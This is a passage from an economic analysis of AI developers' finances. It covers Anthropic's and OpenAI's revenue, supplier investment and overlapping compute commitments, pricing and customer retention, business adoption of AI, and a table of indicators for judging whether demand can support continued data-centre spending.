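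Investment by suppliers makes the accounts harder to interpret. Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and others agreed to invest another $26 billion when it went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026). Anthropic buys computing from several of these companies, so some of their investment may return to them as sales. But $26 billion is less than four months of Anthropic's revenue at October's rate, so this money can't explain most of its growth.

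Commitments can overlap in the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion in commitments, and Anthropic owes Google's cloud business about $121 billion. When Google orders chips to serve Anthropic, the same data centre can appear in both companies' totals. The commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $3.6 trillion, which is more than they will spend on equipment because some of it is counted twice.

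### How deep demand goes

As AI gets cheaper, revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Without price cuts and discounts since the second quarter, it would have been about $17.6 billion. The company's average price therefore fell only about 3 percent, while use, valued at second-quarter prices, grew 52 percent.

These figures don't show how much of the extra use came from lower prices, because Anthropic's models and customer base changed too. They do suggest that customers have mostly chosen better models over smaller bills. If customers became content with last year's capability, revenue per request could drop much faster than 3 percent a quarter.

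Some customers are already looking for savings. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download, as their AI costs exceeded budgets. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to rely more on its own models. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so its growth could slow noticeably if either spent less.

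Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Since total revenue grew about 12-fold over the year, roughly three quarters of it seems to come from those customers. Anthropic's growth depends more on how much they expand their use than on how quickly other companies first try AI.

OpenAI's user base is much broader but pays less. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5 percent of its weekly users. Its new advertising business brings in $3 billion a year at the latest rate, about $2.50 per weekly user. Advertising could grow a great deal, but most of these users have so far contributed little money towards the next model.

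Adoption across the whole economy is rising steadily. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to August 2026 figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI. Adoption is growing much more slowly than AI revenue, which again suggests that heavy users provide most of the money.

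Companies that use AI have been slower to profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Companies may pay for AI before they learn to profit from it, but they are unlikely to keep increasing their budgets for years if the profits don't follow.

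Programming is the most important case because coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may go into useful internal tools that firms never release. But if most of the extra code brings in no sales and saves no wages, customers have good reason to spend less on these tools.

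### What the next two years could show

Revenue would have to grow at least threefold a year to keep up with the developers' spending on computing. The thresholds below are rough judgements based on that rate and the figures above.

| Figure to watch | Latest value | Demand supports the pace if | Demand does not support it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI | About $131 billion | It passes $390 billion by late 2027 | It is still below $260 billion by late 2027 |
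| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then lower | It stays near $2 as new capacity opens | It falls towards $1 |
| Free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Negative | It turns positive by 2028 while capex keeps growing | It stays negative through 2028, or recovers only after cuts |
| Orders for technology companies' bonds | Less than twice the amount on offer in July 2026 | They hold up without much higher interest rates | Companies cancel projects because they can't borrow |
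| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37 percent | The share rises clearly in 2027 and 2028 | It stays flat while AI bills grow |

The first two figures matter most because they show whether customers are paying for additional computing. Free cash flow is easier to misread. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the third quarter of 2027, so another negative quarter before then would be little new evidence. A sudden improvement could be a bad sign for scaling, since the quickest way for a company to produce cash is to stop building data centres.
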